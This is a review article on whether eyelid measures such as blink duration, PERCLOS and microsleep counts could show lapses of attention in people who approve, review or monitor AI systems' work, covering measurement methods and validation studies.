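# Blink duration and microsleeps as a check on the attentiveness of people who supervise AI systems

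## Why watch the eyelids of a person who supervises an AI system?

Researchers use a camera or special eyewear to measure signs of sleepiness in the eyelids. The main measures are blink duration, the time from when the eyelids start to close until they finish reopening; PERCLOS, the percentage of a time window in which the eyes are at least 80 percent closed; and the number of microsleeps, brief involuntary episodes of sleep that camera systems infer from a closure of more than about a second. These measures are best known for detecting sleepy drivers. An organisation could point the same camera at a person who supervises an AI system by approving its actions, reviewing its output or watching it run with the power to intervene.

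Organisations rely on human supervisors to stop an AI system's bad actions, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Afterwards, the organisation usually has a record of approvals, but a click from someone half asleep leaves the same entry as one made after careful reading. An employer who wants to know whether the night reviewer was still attentive at four in the morning therefore needs other evidence, which could include the reviewer's eyelid movements.

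### Three supervisory jobs

Some supervisors approve actions one at a time. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that writes, edits and runs code over many steps, stops for a programmer's approval before deleting a folder. Other supervisors review finished work. A radiologist compares an AI tool's draft report on a head scan with the images and corrects it before anyone treats the patient. Others monitor systems live, such as a control room operator who watches a group of automated vehicles and has to halt any that heads for a closed road.

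The difference matters because a brief eye closure can do more harm in some of these jobs than in others. The request to delete the folder and the draft report both remain until someone responds. A programmer who nods off for three seconds will still find the prompt on the screen, and any harm comes from reading it badly while drowsy. The control-room operator may miss the vehicle passing the barrier in those three seconds. Most research on drowsiness concerns work like the operator's, where events happen whether or not anyone is watching, so its findings apply less directly to approving requests and reviewing reports.

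### What effective oversight requires

Attention is only part of what a supervisor needs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. They divide the work into monitoring and intervention. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene successfully, the overseer needs the skill, authority and willingness to act, and a workable action has to exist at that moment.

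An eyelid measure is relevant mainly to detection, and only to part of it. Gaube and colleagues list several things that impede detection, including badly designed interfaces, too little time to see a cue, and deficits in the overseer's attention, motivation and training. A radiologist with wide-open eyes may still lack the earlier scan that would reveal the AI tool's mistake, or permission to change the report. The framework also separates real-time oversight from slower kinds, such as when a developer tracks a model's errors over weeks and then retrains it. Momentary sleepiness is mainly a problem for real-time oversight, because the developer can return to the data the next day.

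### Why supervisors miss things

An employer who finds that a supervisor has let an AI system's bad action through would want to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Rest helps a sleepy supervisor much more than one who trusts the system too readily.

Sleepiness is the tendency to fall asleep, and drowsiness is the state between waking and sleep. Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*, explain that in sleep-deprived people an involuntary drive to fall asleep competes with a deliberate effort to stay alert. The balance between the two changes from moment to moment, so a sleepy person may respond normally several times in a row and then, without warning, respond very late or not at all.

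The vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on, also affects people who have slept well. N. H. Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of it in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories in which detections fell over watches of up to two hours, from about 85 to 75 percent in one case and from roughly 70 to just above 50 percent in the other two. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

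Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Observers may lose sensitivity, so that they distinguish signals from background less well, or they may shift their criterion and demand stronger evidence before they report anything. Klein and Feltmate stress that observers may also stop attending to the display entirely for stretches of the watch because they have fallen asleep, looked away or started thinking about something else. Researchers cannot easily distinguish such stretches from a combined change in sensitivity and criterion by counting hits and false alarms. Recording the eyelids could at least show which observers had fallen asleep.

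How soon the decline begins in real workplaces is also debatable. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that the vigilance problem remains unsolved after more than seventy years of research. They cite a review, which Sharpe co-wrote, that found performance falling within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. The effects often exceeded 0.70 on partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in scores is associated with one factor after leaving out variation assigned to other factors. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. This goes further than the statistic supports, because the variation left out can include steady differences between people. They acknowledge that laboratory results do not always carry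 over to operational settings and that experienced operators sometimes compensate.

Sharpe and colleagues' point about AI is easier to accept. When a tool does the detecting, the human is left to watch for its rare failures, which they call perhaps the worst possible fit for human attention. This describes live monitoring well, but it is a weaker description of a programmer answering frequent prompts, because the programmer has to respond to each one.

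*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) defines mind wandering as thoughts that are unrelated to the task. For example, a reviewer can look at the code while planning dinner.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. A radiologist who reads "no bleeding" in an AI-drafted report and then searches the scan less thoroughly may be fully alert. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many permission prompts, need not involve sleepiness either, despite its name. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about everyday use of AI. One interviewee described checking the system's work at first, then letting it carry on once it had proved reliable. That is a judgement about whether checking is worth the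 trouble, and it is sometimes sensible. Another interviewee said of being very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

### The argument that agents wear their supervisors down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of AI agents makes these failures more likely. Their summary is that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly interrupts its user for permission. The user takes shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its stated plan says. The user also practises the underlying task less and loses the skill needed to spot an error. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss as an irony of automation, because the more the machine does, the less prepared the operator is when it fails.

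The last step is training, for which developers often use human feedback. If they count a tired person's quick approval as a sign of good work, the system may come to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as potential and do not measure it. Their position paper draws on older research on automation, programmers' accounts of their own boredom, studies of how people rely on AI output, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model.

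One objection is that users will adapt to supervising agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This makes supervising an agent harder than judging search results, but it does not show that people will fail to learn it. Only studies that follow supervisors over months could settle that.

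Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. They would also track whether review time shrinks while the approval rate stays the same. None of these needs a camera. Eyelid measures would fit best with the breaks, as a way to decide when a reviewer needs one. The paper raises two problems with monitoring reviewers' behaviour that would also apply to eyelid measures. Such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and people learn to satisfy a measure once it has consequences for them.

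### Two standard measures of sleepiness

To judge an eyelid measure, researchers need something to compare it with. They most often use a reaction test and a self-rating.

The standard psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) lasts ten minutes. The person watches a red box on a screen and presses a button as soon as a millisecond counter appears in it, at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. Basner and Dinges count a response of 500 milliseconds or slower as a lapse, and a press without a signal, or within 100 milliseconds of one, as a false start. They gave the test to 31 people whom they kept awake for 33 hours and to 43 people who spent only four hours in bed on each of five nights. The scores based on lapses and on response speed showed sleep loss best. On these scores, the average change was 1.59 to 1.94 times the standard deviation of the individual changes after the night without sleep, and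 0.88 to 1.21 times after the short nights. Sleep researchers rely on the test because these effects are large.

However, Basner and Dinges note that lapses can follow from time on task as well as from sleep loss, so the cause cannot be inferred from a lapse alone. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 30 people at intervals during a PVT what they had been thinking about. The participants reported unintentional mind wandering about 42 percent of the time and intentional mind wandering about 26 percent. The PVT is also very different from review work. Reviewers do not have to approve a code change within half a second, and a person who can press a button promptly may still misread the change.

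The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) has one question, which people answer by rating their sleepiness over the past ten minutes from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A rating of 7 or more may indicate impaired performance, according to *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research*. The same review cites a study of 16 women in which higher ratings correlated moderately (0.56) with slower reactions and more lapses.

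People may notice their sleepiness before their performance suffers. In *Awareness of sleepiness*, Manousakis, Mann and colleagues kept 18 healthy young adults awake for 40 hours and found that ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) rose three hours before performance on the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) fell. If that held for night-shift reviewers, asking them how sleepy they are would be a cheap alternative to a camera. But reviewers who expect to lose the shift's pay for reporting high sleepiness have a reason to understate it.

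### Why the eyelids are a candidate

The PVT interrupts work for ten minutes each time, and the KSS depends on a candid answer. A camera near the screen can record the eyelids throughout a shift without interrupting the work. As a person nears sleep, the eyelids close more slowly and stay closed longer. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites an experiment on real roads in which blink measures, among them total blink duration, reliably detected impaired driving in severely sleep-deprived people. The measures agreed with how often drivers left their lane or had to end the drive early. The *Foreword* to a collection in honour of David Dinges, who invented the PVT and helped to develop PERCLOS, ranks PERCLOS among the most sensitive unobtrusive tools for measuring impairment from sleep loss, though a tribute can be expected to favour his work.

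Severe sleep deprivation is easier to detect from blinks than the tiredness of a reviewer in the seventh hour of an ordinary shift. People also differ in how they blink, and according to *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025), the accuracy of blink-based measures depends heavily on the camera's resolution and frame rate. Sharpe and colleagues know of no safety-critical field that has established validated standards to support routine use of systems that monitor an operator's attention.

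### No direct test so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether eyelid closure or blink duration reveals failing attention in people who supervise AI systems. The evidence comes from driving, aviation, laboratory vigilance tasks and one large study of approval prompts, and applying any of it to review work is an inference.

In the closest experiment, by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes failed visibly. The researchers recorded gaze, heart signals and computer activity, but do not list eyelid closure. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault.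 People can make such errors while fully awake, so an eyelid measure would probably have missed many of them.

Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, compared students programming with and without an AI assistant. They found a higher blink rate with the assistant in only the second of two tasks, and interpreted it as lower mental engagement. Blink rate does not show how long each blink lasts, and writing code with help is a different job from approving an agent's actions. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) used an eye tracker with 37 people as they evaluated code from an AI assistant or a human peer, but it studied where they looked.

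The nearest precedent for using PERCLOS (the share of time a person's eyes are mostly closed) to monitor people who supervise AI comes from drivers of automated cars. In the simulator study *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021), people sat for about an hour in a car that drove itself, with nothing else to do, while an eye tracker recorded their eyelids. The researchers used PERCLOS to measure fatigue and tried to predict it from less intrusive signals. The drive included no hazards, so the experiment could not show whether drivers whose eyes were closing would have missed one.

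## How are blink duration, eye closure and microsleeps measured?

Every eyelid measure is based on how far the eye is open at each moment. On a graph of eye opening over time, a blink appears as a dip. The line is high and nearly flat while the person looks at the screen. It drops steeply in the closing phase, briefly stays near the bottom in the closed phase, and rises more slowly as the eye reopens. Researchers can measure the width of a dip, the steepness of its sides, or the share of a minute that the line spends near the bottom.

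### How long a blink lasts

Culemann, Hooge and colleagues (2026) recorded this curve in detail in *Blink parameters are confounded by vertical eye orientation in video-based eye tracking*. They asked 17 people to blink on cue and filmed their eyelids at 500 frames per second while a laboratory eye tracker followed the pupil. When participants looked slightly upward, their eyes were 12 mm open before a blink, and the opening narrowed by about 10.6 mm during it. The eyes closed at up to 244 mm per second and reopened at up to 145 mm per second.

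The measured duration of a blink depends on when researchers decide it starts and ends. Culemann and colleagues compared three rules on these recordings. The average blink lasted 333 milliseconds (ms) from the start of the eyelid's movement until it came to rest, 229 ms from the pupil's disappearance to its recovery in the eye tracker's signal, and 154 ms from the point where the eyelid was halfway down to the point where it was halfway up again. If an employer set a limit of 300 ms, the average blink would be too long under the first rule but only about half the limit under the third.

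In *BLINKER*, Kleifges, Bigdely-Shamlo and colleagues (2017) measured blinks with electrodes and found a similar spread. In their largest collection of recordings, the average blink lasted 120 ms at half its height and 320 ms from base to base.

Software for studying ordinary blinks may also discard the long closures that matter most for sleepiness. The driving-simulator study *From Raw Gaze to Meaningful Features* (2025) accepts only blinks of 100 to 400 ms and ignores any gap in the pupil signal longer than two seconds. Its blink data would therefore omit a driver nodding off for 1.5 seconds.

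### PERCLOS

PERCLOS does not depend on where each blink starts and ends. Its formula is:

PERCLOS = 100 × (time with the eyes at least 80 percent closed) ÷ (length of the time window)

Wierwille and colleagues introduced PERCLOS in a 1994 driving-simulator study, measuring it over one-minute windows. According to the Federal Highway Administration's 1998 technical brief *PERCLOS*, the measure reflects slow closures, or "droops", rather than blinks. But the formula alone does not remove blinks, so researchers have to decide whether to count them.

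Suppose a reviewer blinks 15 times in one minute, closing their eyes for 0.2 seconds each time, and also nods off twice for 1.5 seconds each. The blinks add up to 3 seconds and the long closures to another 3. PERCLOS is then 10 percent (6 ÷ 60) if blinks count and 5 percent (3 ÷ 60) if they don't. A wide-awake colleague who blinks 30 times in a minute, also for 0.2 seconds each, would score 10 percent with blinks included but zero without them.

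The 0.2 seconds per blink is a high, round estimate. In the blinks that Culemann and colleagues recorded, the eyes were more than half closed for only 154 ms, so they were at least 80 percent closed for even less time. At 0.1 seconds per blink, the first reviewer's PERCLOS would be 7.5 percent with blinks included.

Published studies differ on which eye closures they count. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) lists some that leave out closures shorter than 250, 400 or 500 ms and some that include them all. Most treat an eye as closed when it is less than 20 percent open, but a few use 25 or 30 percent. They also define "fully open" differently, as the eye at its widest, a gap as tall as the iris, or a completely uncovered pupil. If a 4 mm pupil sits in the middle of a 12 mm iris, an eyelid that covers 80 percent of the pupil leaves 40 percent of the iris's height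 uncovered, so the eye is closed by the pupil definition but well short of closed by the iris definition.

Abe also notes that instruments recording the same person at the same time can produce different PERCLOS values. A related measure, the percentage of time with eyes closed (%TEC), is the share of each minute in which an instrument classes the eyes as closed, using its own threshold. It is measured with infrared eyewear, and at least one study has reported it as PERCLOS, which adds to the confusion.

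The length of the window also affects PERCLOS. François, Hoyoux and colleagues (2016), in *Tests of a New Drowsiness Characterization and Monitoring System*, calculated it over 20 seconds. One closure of 1.5 seconds adds 7.5 percentage points to that score, but would add only 2.5 over a minute. A shorter window therefore makes the score respond faster to a single closure, but also makes it fluctuate more.

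In the study that the Federal Highway Administration summarised, researchers kept 14 men awake for 42 hours. Trained scorers, rather than software, watched videos of the men and rated how far their eyes were closed from moment to moment. Glare from other equipment made four of the 14 sets of recordings unusable. The researchers also tried a 70 percent threshold, and a score called EYEMEAS that averages the square of the closure percentage. Squaring gives an eye that is 80 percent closed four times the weight of one that is 40 percent closed.

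### Eyelid speed and the Johns Drowsiness Scale

The slowing of a drowsy person's eyelids is most marked when the eyes reopen. The sleep researcher Murray Johns proposed measuring it with the amplitude-velocity ratio:

Amplitude-velocity ratio = (greatest distance the eyelid moves) ÷ (greatest speed it reaches)

Researchers divide the distance the eyelid moves by its speed, which gives one ratio for closing and another for reopening, usually stated in hundredths of a second. With the averages from Culemann and colleagues, the closing ratio is 10.6 ÷ 244, or about 4.3 hundredths of a second, and the reopening ratio is 10.6 ÷ 145, or about 7.3. Kleifges and colleagues cite Johns's finding that the closing ratio averaged about 4 in alert people and about 7 in sleep-deprived people. The sleep-deprived average came from stretches of normal blinks mixed with stretches of very slow ones.

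The ratio is useful because the sensor does not have to measure the eyelid's movement in millimetres. If the sensor's signal is twice as strong for one person as for another, the measured distance and speed both double, and the ratio stays the same.

Johns, Tucker and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring eye and eyelid movements by infrared reflectance oculography to measure drowsiness*, combined such ratios with blink durations in the Johns Drowsiness Scale, which runs from 0 to 10. They argue against relying on one variable because the separate parts of a blink do not slow down together. To build the scale, they gave 50 volunteers a reaction test after a normal night and again after a night without sleep. They then compared 477 minutes from alert people with 327 minutes in which a drowsy person failed at least once to respond within two seconds. A regression, which finds the weights that best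 separate the two groups, produced this sum:

0.41 × (variation in blink duration) + 0.37 × (reopening ratio) + 0.16 × (time the eyelids stay closed) − 0.12 × (closing ratio)

Each term is a variable's value for one minute, expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below its average. The researchers first took the logarithm of the values where that suited the data. They converted the sum to a scale on which alert minutes had the target value 1 and drowsy minutes 9, then set negative scores to 0 and scores above 10 to 10. Because the four variables overlap, each weight describes what a variable adds once the other three are known, so the minus sign does not mean that slow closing indicates alertness.

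On the finished scale, alert minutes averaged 2.5, drowsy minutes with a missed response averaged 6.8, and minutes after sleep loss with no missed response averaged 5.6. A later study, *Caffeine may disrupt the impact of real-time drowsiness on cognitive performance* (2021), treats scores up to 4.4 as low risk, 4.5 to 4.9 as moderate and above 5 as critical. By these limits, a sleep-deprived person can reach the critical range while still answering every signal. The company behind the eyewear paid the salaries of Johns and his colleagues, and Johns owned shares in it.

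### What counts as a microsleep

Researchers define a microsleep by brain waves, by behaviour or by eye closure alone, and the choice changes how many they find.

Electrodes on the scalp record brain waves as an electroencephalogram (EEG). As a person falls asleep, slower theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) replace the alpha waves (8 to 12) of relaxed wakefulness. *Misinterpreting Electrophysiology in Human Cognitive Neuroscience* (2026) uses recordings in which experts marked a microsleep when this change lasted 1 to 15 seconds and the eyes were at least 80 percent closed. *Eyelid Closure Behavior of Patients with Idiopathic and Nonorganic Hypersomnia* (2023) sets the minimum at three seconds. The review *Sleepiness as a Local Phenomenon* (2019) also sets the maximum at 15 seconds but does not require closed eyes, because people sometimes have episodes of sleep-like brain waves without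 closing their eyes, which an eyelid camera would miss.

Microsleeps are often defined behaviourally as episodes of 0.5 to 15 seconds in which a person's eyes droop and they stop responding. Some researchers identify them from responses alone. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* (2025) counts any response slower than three seconds on the PVT, the standard reaction test, as a behavioural microsleep, on the grounds that the eyes are closed in about 95 percent of such cases.

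Camera systems usually have to identify microsleeps from eye closure alone. François and colleagues set the minimum closure at half a second. *How and when EEG reflects changes in neuronal connectivity* (2023) sets it at one second and calls the events "ocular microsleeps" to distinguish them from microsleeps found in brain waves. A Virginia Tech report, *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds*, counts only closures longer than two seconds and calls them extended eye closures. If a control-room operator's eyes close for 0.7, 1.4 and 2.6 seconds during a shift, these thresholds give three, two and one events, respectively.

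A low threshold also picks up eye closures unrelated to sleep. *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness* (2021), a paper on Europe's car-safety rating programme, warns that a half-second rule would count yawning and squinting as microsleeps. It favours rules that also check for a nodding head or earlier signs of drowsiness.

*Frequent lapses of responsiveness during an extended visuomotor tracking task* (Peiris, Jones and colleagues, 2006) shows how much the count can vary within a single set of recordings. Fifteen men who had slept normally sat in a warm, dim room and used a steering wheel to keep an arrow on a moving target for an hour in each of two afternoon sessions. Software detected when the arrow stopped while the target kept moving. A researcher who did not know the tracking results separately marked signs of sleep on video,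 such as long eye closures and head nodding.

| What counts as an event | Events per hour |
|---|---|
| Arrow stopped and signs of sleep on video | 15.2 |
| Arrow stopped | 23.3 |
| Signs of sleep on video | 35.1 |
| Either sign | 39.3 |

The video count exceeded the tracking count mainly because a man who had dozed off often let the arrow drift instead of stopping it. Brain waves correlated only weakly with the strictest count, never more strongly than 0.13. Peiris and colleagues also kept a separate category for men who closed their eyes on purpose while alert, typically to rest them. A reviewer may rest their eyes this way after hours at a screen, and a system that only times closures cannot distinguish this from sleep.

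### From a camera image to a closure

*Multi-Index Driver Drowsiness Detection Method Based on Driver's Facial Recognition* (Quiles-Cucarella, Cano-Bernet and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical camera method, built for use in cars. It uses a small, cheap computer and an infrared-sensitive camera, with an infrared lamp so that it can also work in the dark.

The software first finds the face by searching a greyscale image for the pattern of edges that a face usually produces. It then places 68 points, called landmarks, on the face. Six surround each eye, with one at each corner, two on the upper eyelid and two on the lower.

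From these six points the software calculates the eye aspect ratio, the height of the eye divided by its width. If p1 and p4 are the corners, p2 and p3 are on the upper eyelid, and p6 and p5 are the points below them, the formula is:

Eye aspect ratio = (distance p2 to p6 + distance p3 to p5) ÷ (2 × distance p1 to p4)

An eye that is 30 pixels wide and 9 pixels high at both places where height is measured has a ratio of 18 ÷ 60, or 0.30. When the person leans towards the camera, height and width grow together, so the ratio barely changes. *SKINOPATHY AI* (2026), which describes a smartphone eye test, gives a range of 0.20 to 0.35 for fully open eyes and a value near zero for closed ones. A ratio of 0.21 could therefore come from one person's fully open eye or from another's that is 40 percent closed.

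For this reason, the software needs a threshold for each person. Quiles-Cucarella and colleagues average the ratio over the first few seconds and treat the eye as closed whenever it falls below three-quarters of that average. For an eye that starts at 0.30, the threshold is 0.225, whereas the usual definition of PERCLOS would put it at about 0.06. Their threshold counts an eye as closed when it is only a quarter closed, so their PERCLOS figures are not comparable with those in most other studies. A personal baseline also makes the threshold too low if the person is already drowsy when the system sets it, because their eyes are already drooping.

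A stricter closure threshold requires a sharper image. At 80 percent closure, an eye that was 9 pixels high is less than 2 pixels high, so an error of one pixel can decide whether it counts as closed. Culemann and colleagues made laboratory recordings with about 8 pixels per millimetre, and the software's measurements of the eye opening still differed from human raters' by 0.8 mm on average. When an eye that was 12 mm open is 80 percent closed, 2.4 mm of the opening remains, and a difference of 0.8 mm is a third of that.

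Finally, the software times the closure. In the system that Quiles-Cucarella and colleagues built, three seconds below the threshold set off a sleep alarm, and more than 20 percent of a minute below it set off a drowsiness alarm. Software can time a closure by multiplying the number of frames by the time between them, but this works only if it uses the true frame rate. If a camera nominally records 30 frames per second but the computer processes only four, a two-second closure covers eight processed frames, which the software would record as about a quarter of a second. Reading the time stamp on each frame avoids this error.

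The same method runs on office equipment. In *Psychological Stress as a Mediator* (2025), people read a text on a laptop for about five minutes while the laptop's built-in camera recorded them through Zoom. The researchers used the same 68 landmarks and set each person's threshold from the first two minutes. They wanted to detect blinks, which requires less precision than measuring how long they last.

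### Frame rate

At 30 frames per second, frames are 33 ms apart. A 150 ms closure covers four or five frames, so the software records it as either 133 or 167 ms. This is a coarse measurement of a single blink. Culemann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drowsy people's blinks were about 56 ms longer than alert people's, which is less than two frames at this rate.

Rounding makes recorded blinks too long about as often as too short, so the errors largely cancel in an average over many blinks. The typical rounding error is about 17 ms for one such blink and under 2 ms for the average of 100. Averaging does not reduce errors that always go in the same direction, such as those caused by a threshold that is too loose.

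At 5 frames per second, frames are 200 ms apart, so a quarter of 150 ms eye closures fall entirely between two frames. Quiles-Cucarella and colleagues used a system that processed only 3 to 4 frames per second, which would miss 40 to 55 percent of these closures. They considered that rate fast enough because drowsy people keep their eyes narrowed for much longer than a blink.

A low frame rate is adequate for measuring PERCLOS if blinks are included. If the eyes are closed 10 percent of the time, about 10 percent of frames will show them closed, provided there are enough frames. A low rate is a problem when researchers want to exclude blinks. At 5 frames per second, a closure that appears in one frame could have lasted 50 ms or 350 ms, so the software cannot reliably apply a limit of 250 ms to exclude blinks. Abe also notes that excluding fast blinks requires a sufficient sampling rate, yet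 the rates in published studies range from 2 to 120 frames per second.

### Electrodes and infrared eyewear

Electrodes above, below or beside the eye record small voltage changes when the eyeball or eyelid moves. They need no light and no view of the face, but they also pick up ordinary eye movements, which software has to separate from blinks. Kleifges and colleagues do this partly by shape, since a blink in the signal looks like a rounded tent, and partly by the closing ratio, since a rapid shift of gaze produces a much sharper rise. Their software filters out slow voltage changes, so it is better suited to brief blinks than to eyes that stay shut. When 14 people kept their eyes closed for about three minutes, it found no usable blinks in any of the recordings, as the researchers had expected. Few reviewers would agree to wear electrodes on the face for a whole shift, so this method is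 more practical as a laboratory reference.

Infrared eyewear is easier to wear. In the glasses that Johns and colleagues describe, a small light below the eye sends 500 invisible pulses per second towards the upper eyelid, and a sensor beside it measures how much light returns. The amount changes as the eyelid covers the eyeball and moves closer to the sensor. The device measures the background light just before each pulse and subtracts it, which keeps sunlight and flickering lamps from distorting the signal. It takes a reading every 2 ms, so it can follow the speed of the eyelid within a single blink, which a camera at 30 frames per second cannot do well. The glasses that François and colleagues used instead carry a high-speed camera that records images of the eye.

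Both kinds of eyewear stay in place when the head turns. A desk camera can't record the eyes when a radiologist turns to a second monitor, but the person only has to sit in front of it. Johns and colleagues criticise cameras for working poorly in changing daylight and with glasses. Light is steadier in an office than in a car, but reflections of the screen in a reviewer's glasses could still hide the eyes.

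### Tests of webcam timing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared blink durations from an ordinary webcam with those from a reference instrument. Recent webcam tests mostly concern where people look. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested two webcam eye trackers in sessions of about 14 minutes, which included a game that made participants move their heads. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) reports that webcam estimates of gaze direction are typically wrong by 3 to 4.5 degrees. The size of a webcam's gaze errors does not show how accurately it times eye closures.

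*Clinically-Validated Innovative Mobile Application for Assessing Blinking and Eyelid Movements* (2025) checked a phone app's blink timing against the judgment of a specialist, who went through the app's videos frame by frame and marked where each blink began and ended. This comparison can reveal where the app chose the wrong frames, but not errors caused by the video itself, such as those from a low frame rate, because the specialist and the app worked from the same frames.

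In the closest recent comparison with a separate instrument, Culemann and colleagues recorded the same blinks with a camera and an eye tracker. But their camera was many times faster than a webcam, participants rested their heads on a support, and all the blinks were deliberate. Even under these conditions, the two instruments' average blink durations differed by about 100 ms, largely because one tracked the eyelid and the other the pupil. Researchers testing a webcam would have to define the start and end of a blink the same way for both instruments, or they could mistake a difference in definition for an error in the webcam's timing.

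## How accurately do eyelid measures detect sleepiness and missed signals?

To test whether an eyelid measure detects sleepiness and missed signals, researchers make people sleepy, record their eyelids during a task, and check whether the measure rises as performance falls. This test is needed because even an accurately timed eye closure does not prove that the person was sleepy or would have missed anything.

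This work on PERCLOS began with the simulator study by Wierwille and colleagues. *Evaluation of Techniques for Ocular Measurement as an Index of Fatigue* (Dinges, Mallis and colleagues, 1998) reports that alert drivers in that study blinked quickly, but drowsy drivers moved their eyelids slowly and sometimes kept them closed for two seconds or more while their eyes rolled upwards and sideways. A high PERCLOS can therefore mean both that the driver is drowsy and that the driver cannot see the road for part of each minute.

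### The 42-hour experiment

In the 42-hour experiment that the Federal Highway Administration summarised, Dinges and colleagues compared PERCLOS with five other technologies. The 14 men took a 20-minute version of the PVT every two hours, and their average number of lapses per test rose about tenfold. Scorers rated the men's eye closure from video and ignored blinks shorter than a quarter of a second.

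The scorers and the companies behind the other technologies received the recordings in scrambled order, apart from each man's first test. They did not know how long each man had been awake or how many lapses he had made. They submitted a drowsiness score for every test and every minute, and an independent statistician compared the scores with the lapses.

The comparison used correlations, calculated separately for each man across his 20 tests. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together along a straight line, 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

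| Measure | Men with usable data | Average correlation with lapses |
|---|---|---|
| PERCLOS, scored from video | 10 | 0.87 |
| Brain waves, first program | 4 | 0.62 |
| Brain waves, second program | 4 | 0.53 |
| Blink rate, from a sensor beside the eye | 6 | 0.57 |
| Head position, two scores | 5 | 0.46 and 0.52 |
| Ratio of closed to open eye, from infrared glasses | 14 | 0.33 |

PERCLOS was also the most consistent across the men, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.97. The men's own ratings of their sleepiness after each test had an average correlation of 0.63 with their lapses.

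The correlation between PERCLOS and lapses fell from 0.87 to 0.63 when both were measured over single minutes, so PERCLOS accounted for roughly 40 percent (0.63 squared) of the minute-to-minute variation in lapses. Dinges and colleagues concluded that a monitoring system would need a window longer than one minute, and probably as long as 20. An employer could therefore use PERCLOS more reliably to detect that a reviewer had been drowsy for the past 20 minutes than to detect that they were drowsy when they approved a particular request.

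The average correlation was still 0.85 over the first 22 hours awake, which ended at about four in the morning, so the result did not depend on extreme sleep loss. Many night-shift reviewers will have been awake for nearly 22 hours by the end of a shift.

Automated eyelid measures may be less accurate than human scoring. The infrared glasses measured something close to PERCLOS without a human scorer, yet they had the lowest average correlation in the experiment, and one man's correlation was −0.49. The good results for PERCLOS in 1998 therefore apply to scoring by trained people watching video. Dinges and colleagues wrote that developers still had to automate the scoring and show that the automated version was valid.

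### Did PERCLOS beat brain waves?

The Federal Highway Administration described PERCLOS as the most reliable and valid of the measures in this experiment. The evidence that PERCLOS outperformed brain waves is weaker than the averages suggest, because each brain-wave program had data from only four men. Dinges and colleagues questioned whether averages from so few people were reliable. One brain-wave program reached a correlation of 0.84 for the man whose lapses PERCLOS tracked worst.

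The choice of task may also have helped PERCLOS. Dinges and colleagues acknowledged that a man whose eyes are closed cannot see the PVT counter and will respond late. Abe replies that PERCLOS also rises when people miss sounds, which they could hear with their eyes shut. This is good evidence that eye closure accompanies a wider loss of alertness, but a visual test may still have given PERCLOS an advantage over brain-wave measures.

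Trutschel, Sirois and colleagues (2011) challenged the claim in *PERCLOS: An Alertness Measure of the Past*. They had 16 young volunteers drive a simulator through the night and rate their sleepiness every two minutes. Software sorted stretches of the recordings into "alert" and "fatigued", and the researchers checked the results against the ratings and against how much the car weaved in its lane. Guessing would have been wrong half the time. Using PERCLOS from three commercial cameras, the software was wrong 26 to 35 percent of the time. Using brain waves and electrical signals from the eyes together, it was wrong about 13 percent of the time judged by the ratings and 10 percent judged by the weaving.

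Those low error rates probably overstate how well the method would work on a new driver. The researchers randomly assigned 80 percent of the data to train the software and 20 percent to test it, so both parts could include data from the same person's night. They also chose the settings that gave the lowest errors on the test data. The best-performing signal included eye movements, so its error rates do not reflect brain waves alone.

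The cameras' full eye-tracking output gave fewer errors than the PERCLOS values calculated from it. Reducing a recording to one percentage evidently discards information about sleepiness, such as how fast the eyes move.

### From simple tests to driving

Abe reviewed the research that followed. In simple vigilance tests, where people watch one spot and respond to a signal, PERCLOS usually detected failures better than blink measures, pupil size, heart rate or brain waves. In driving studies, other measures often did better, including brain waves, steering patterns and blink duration.

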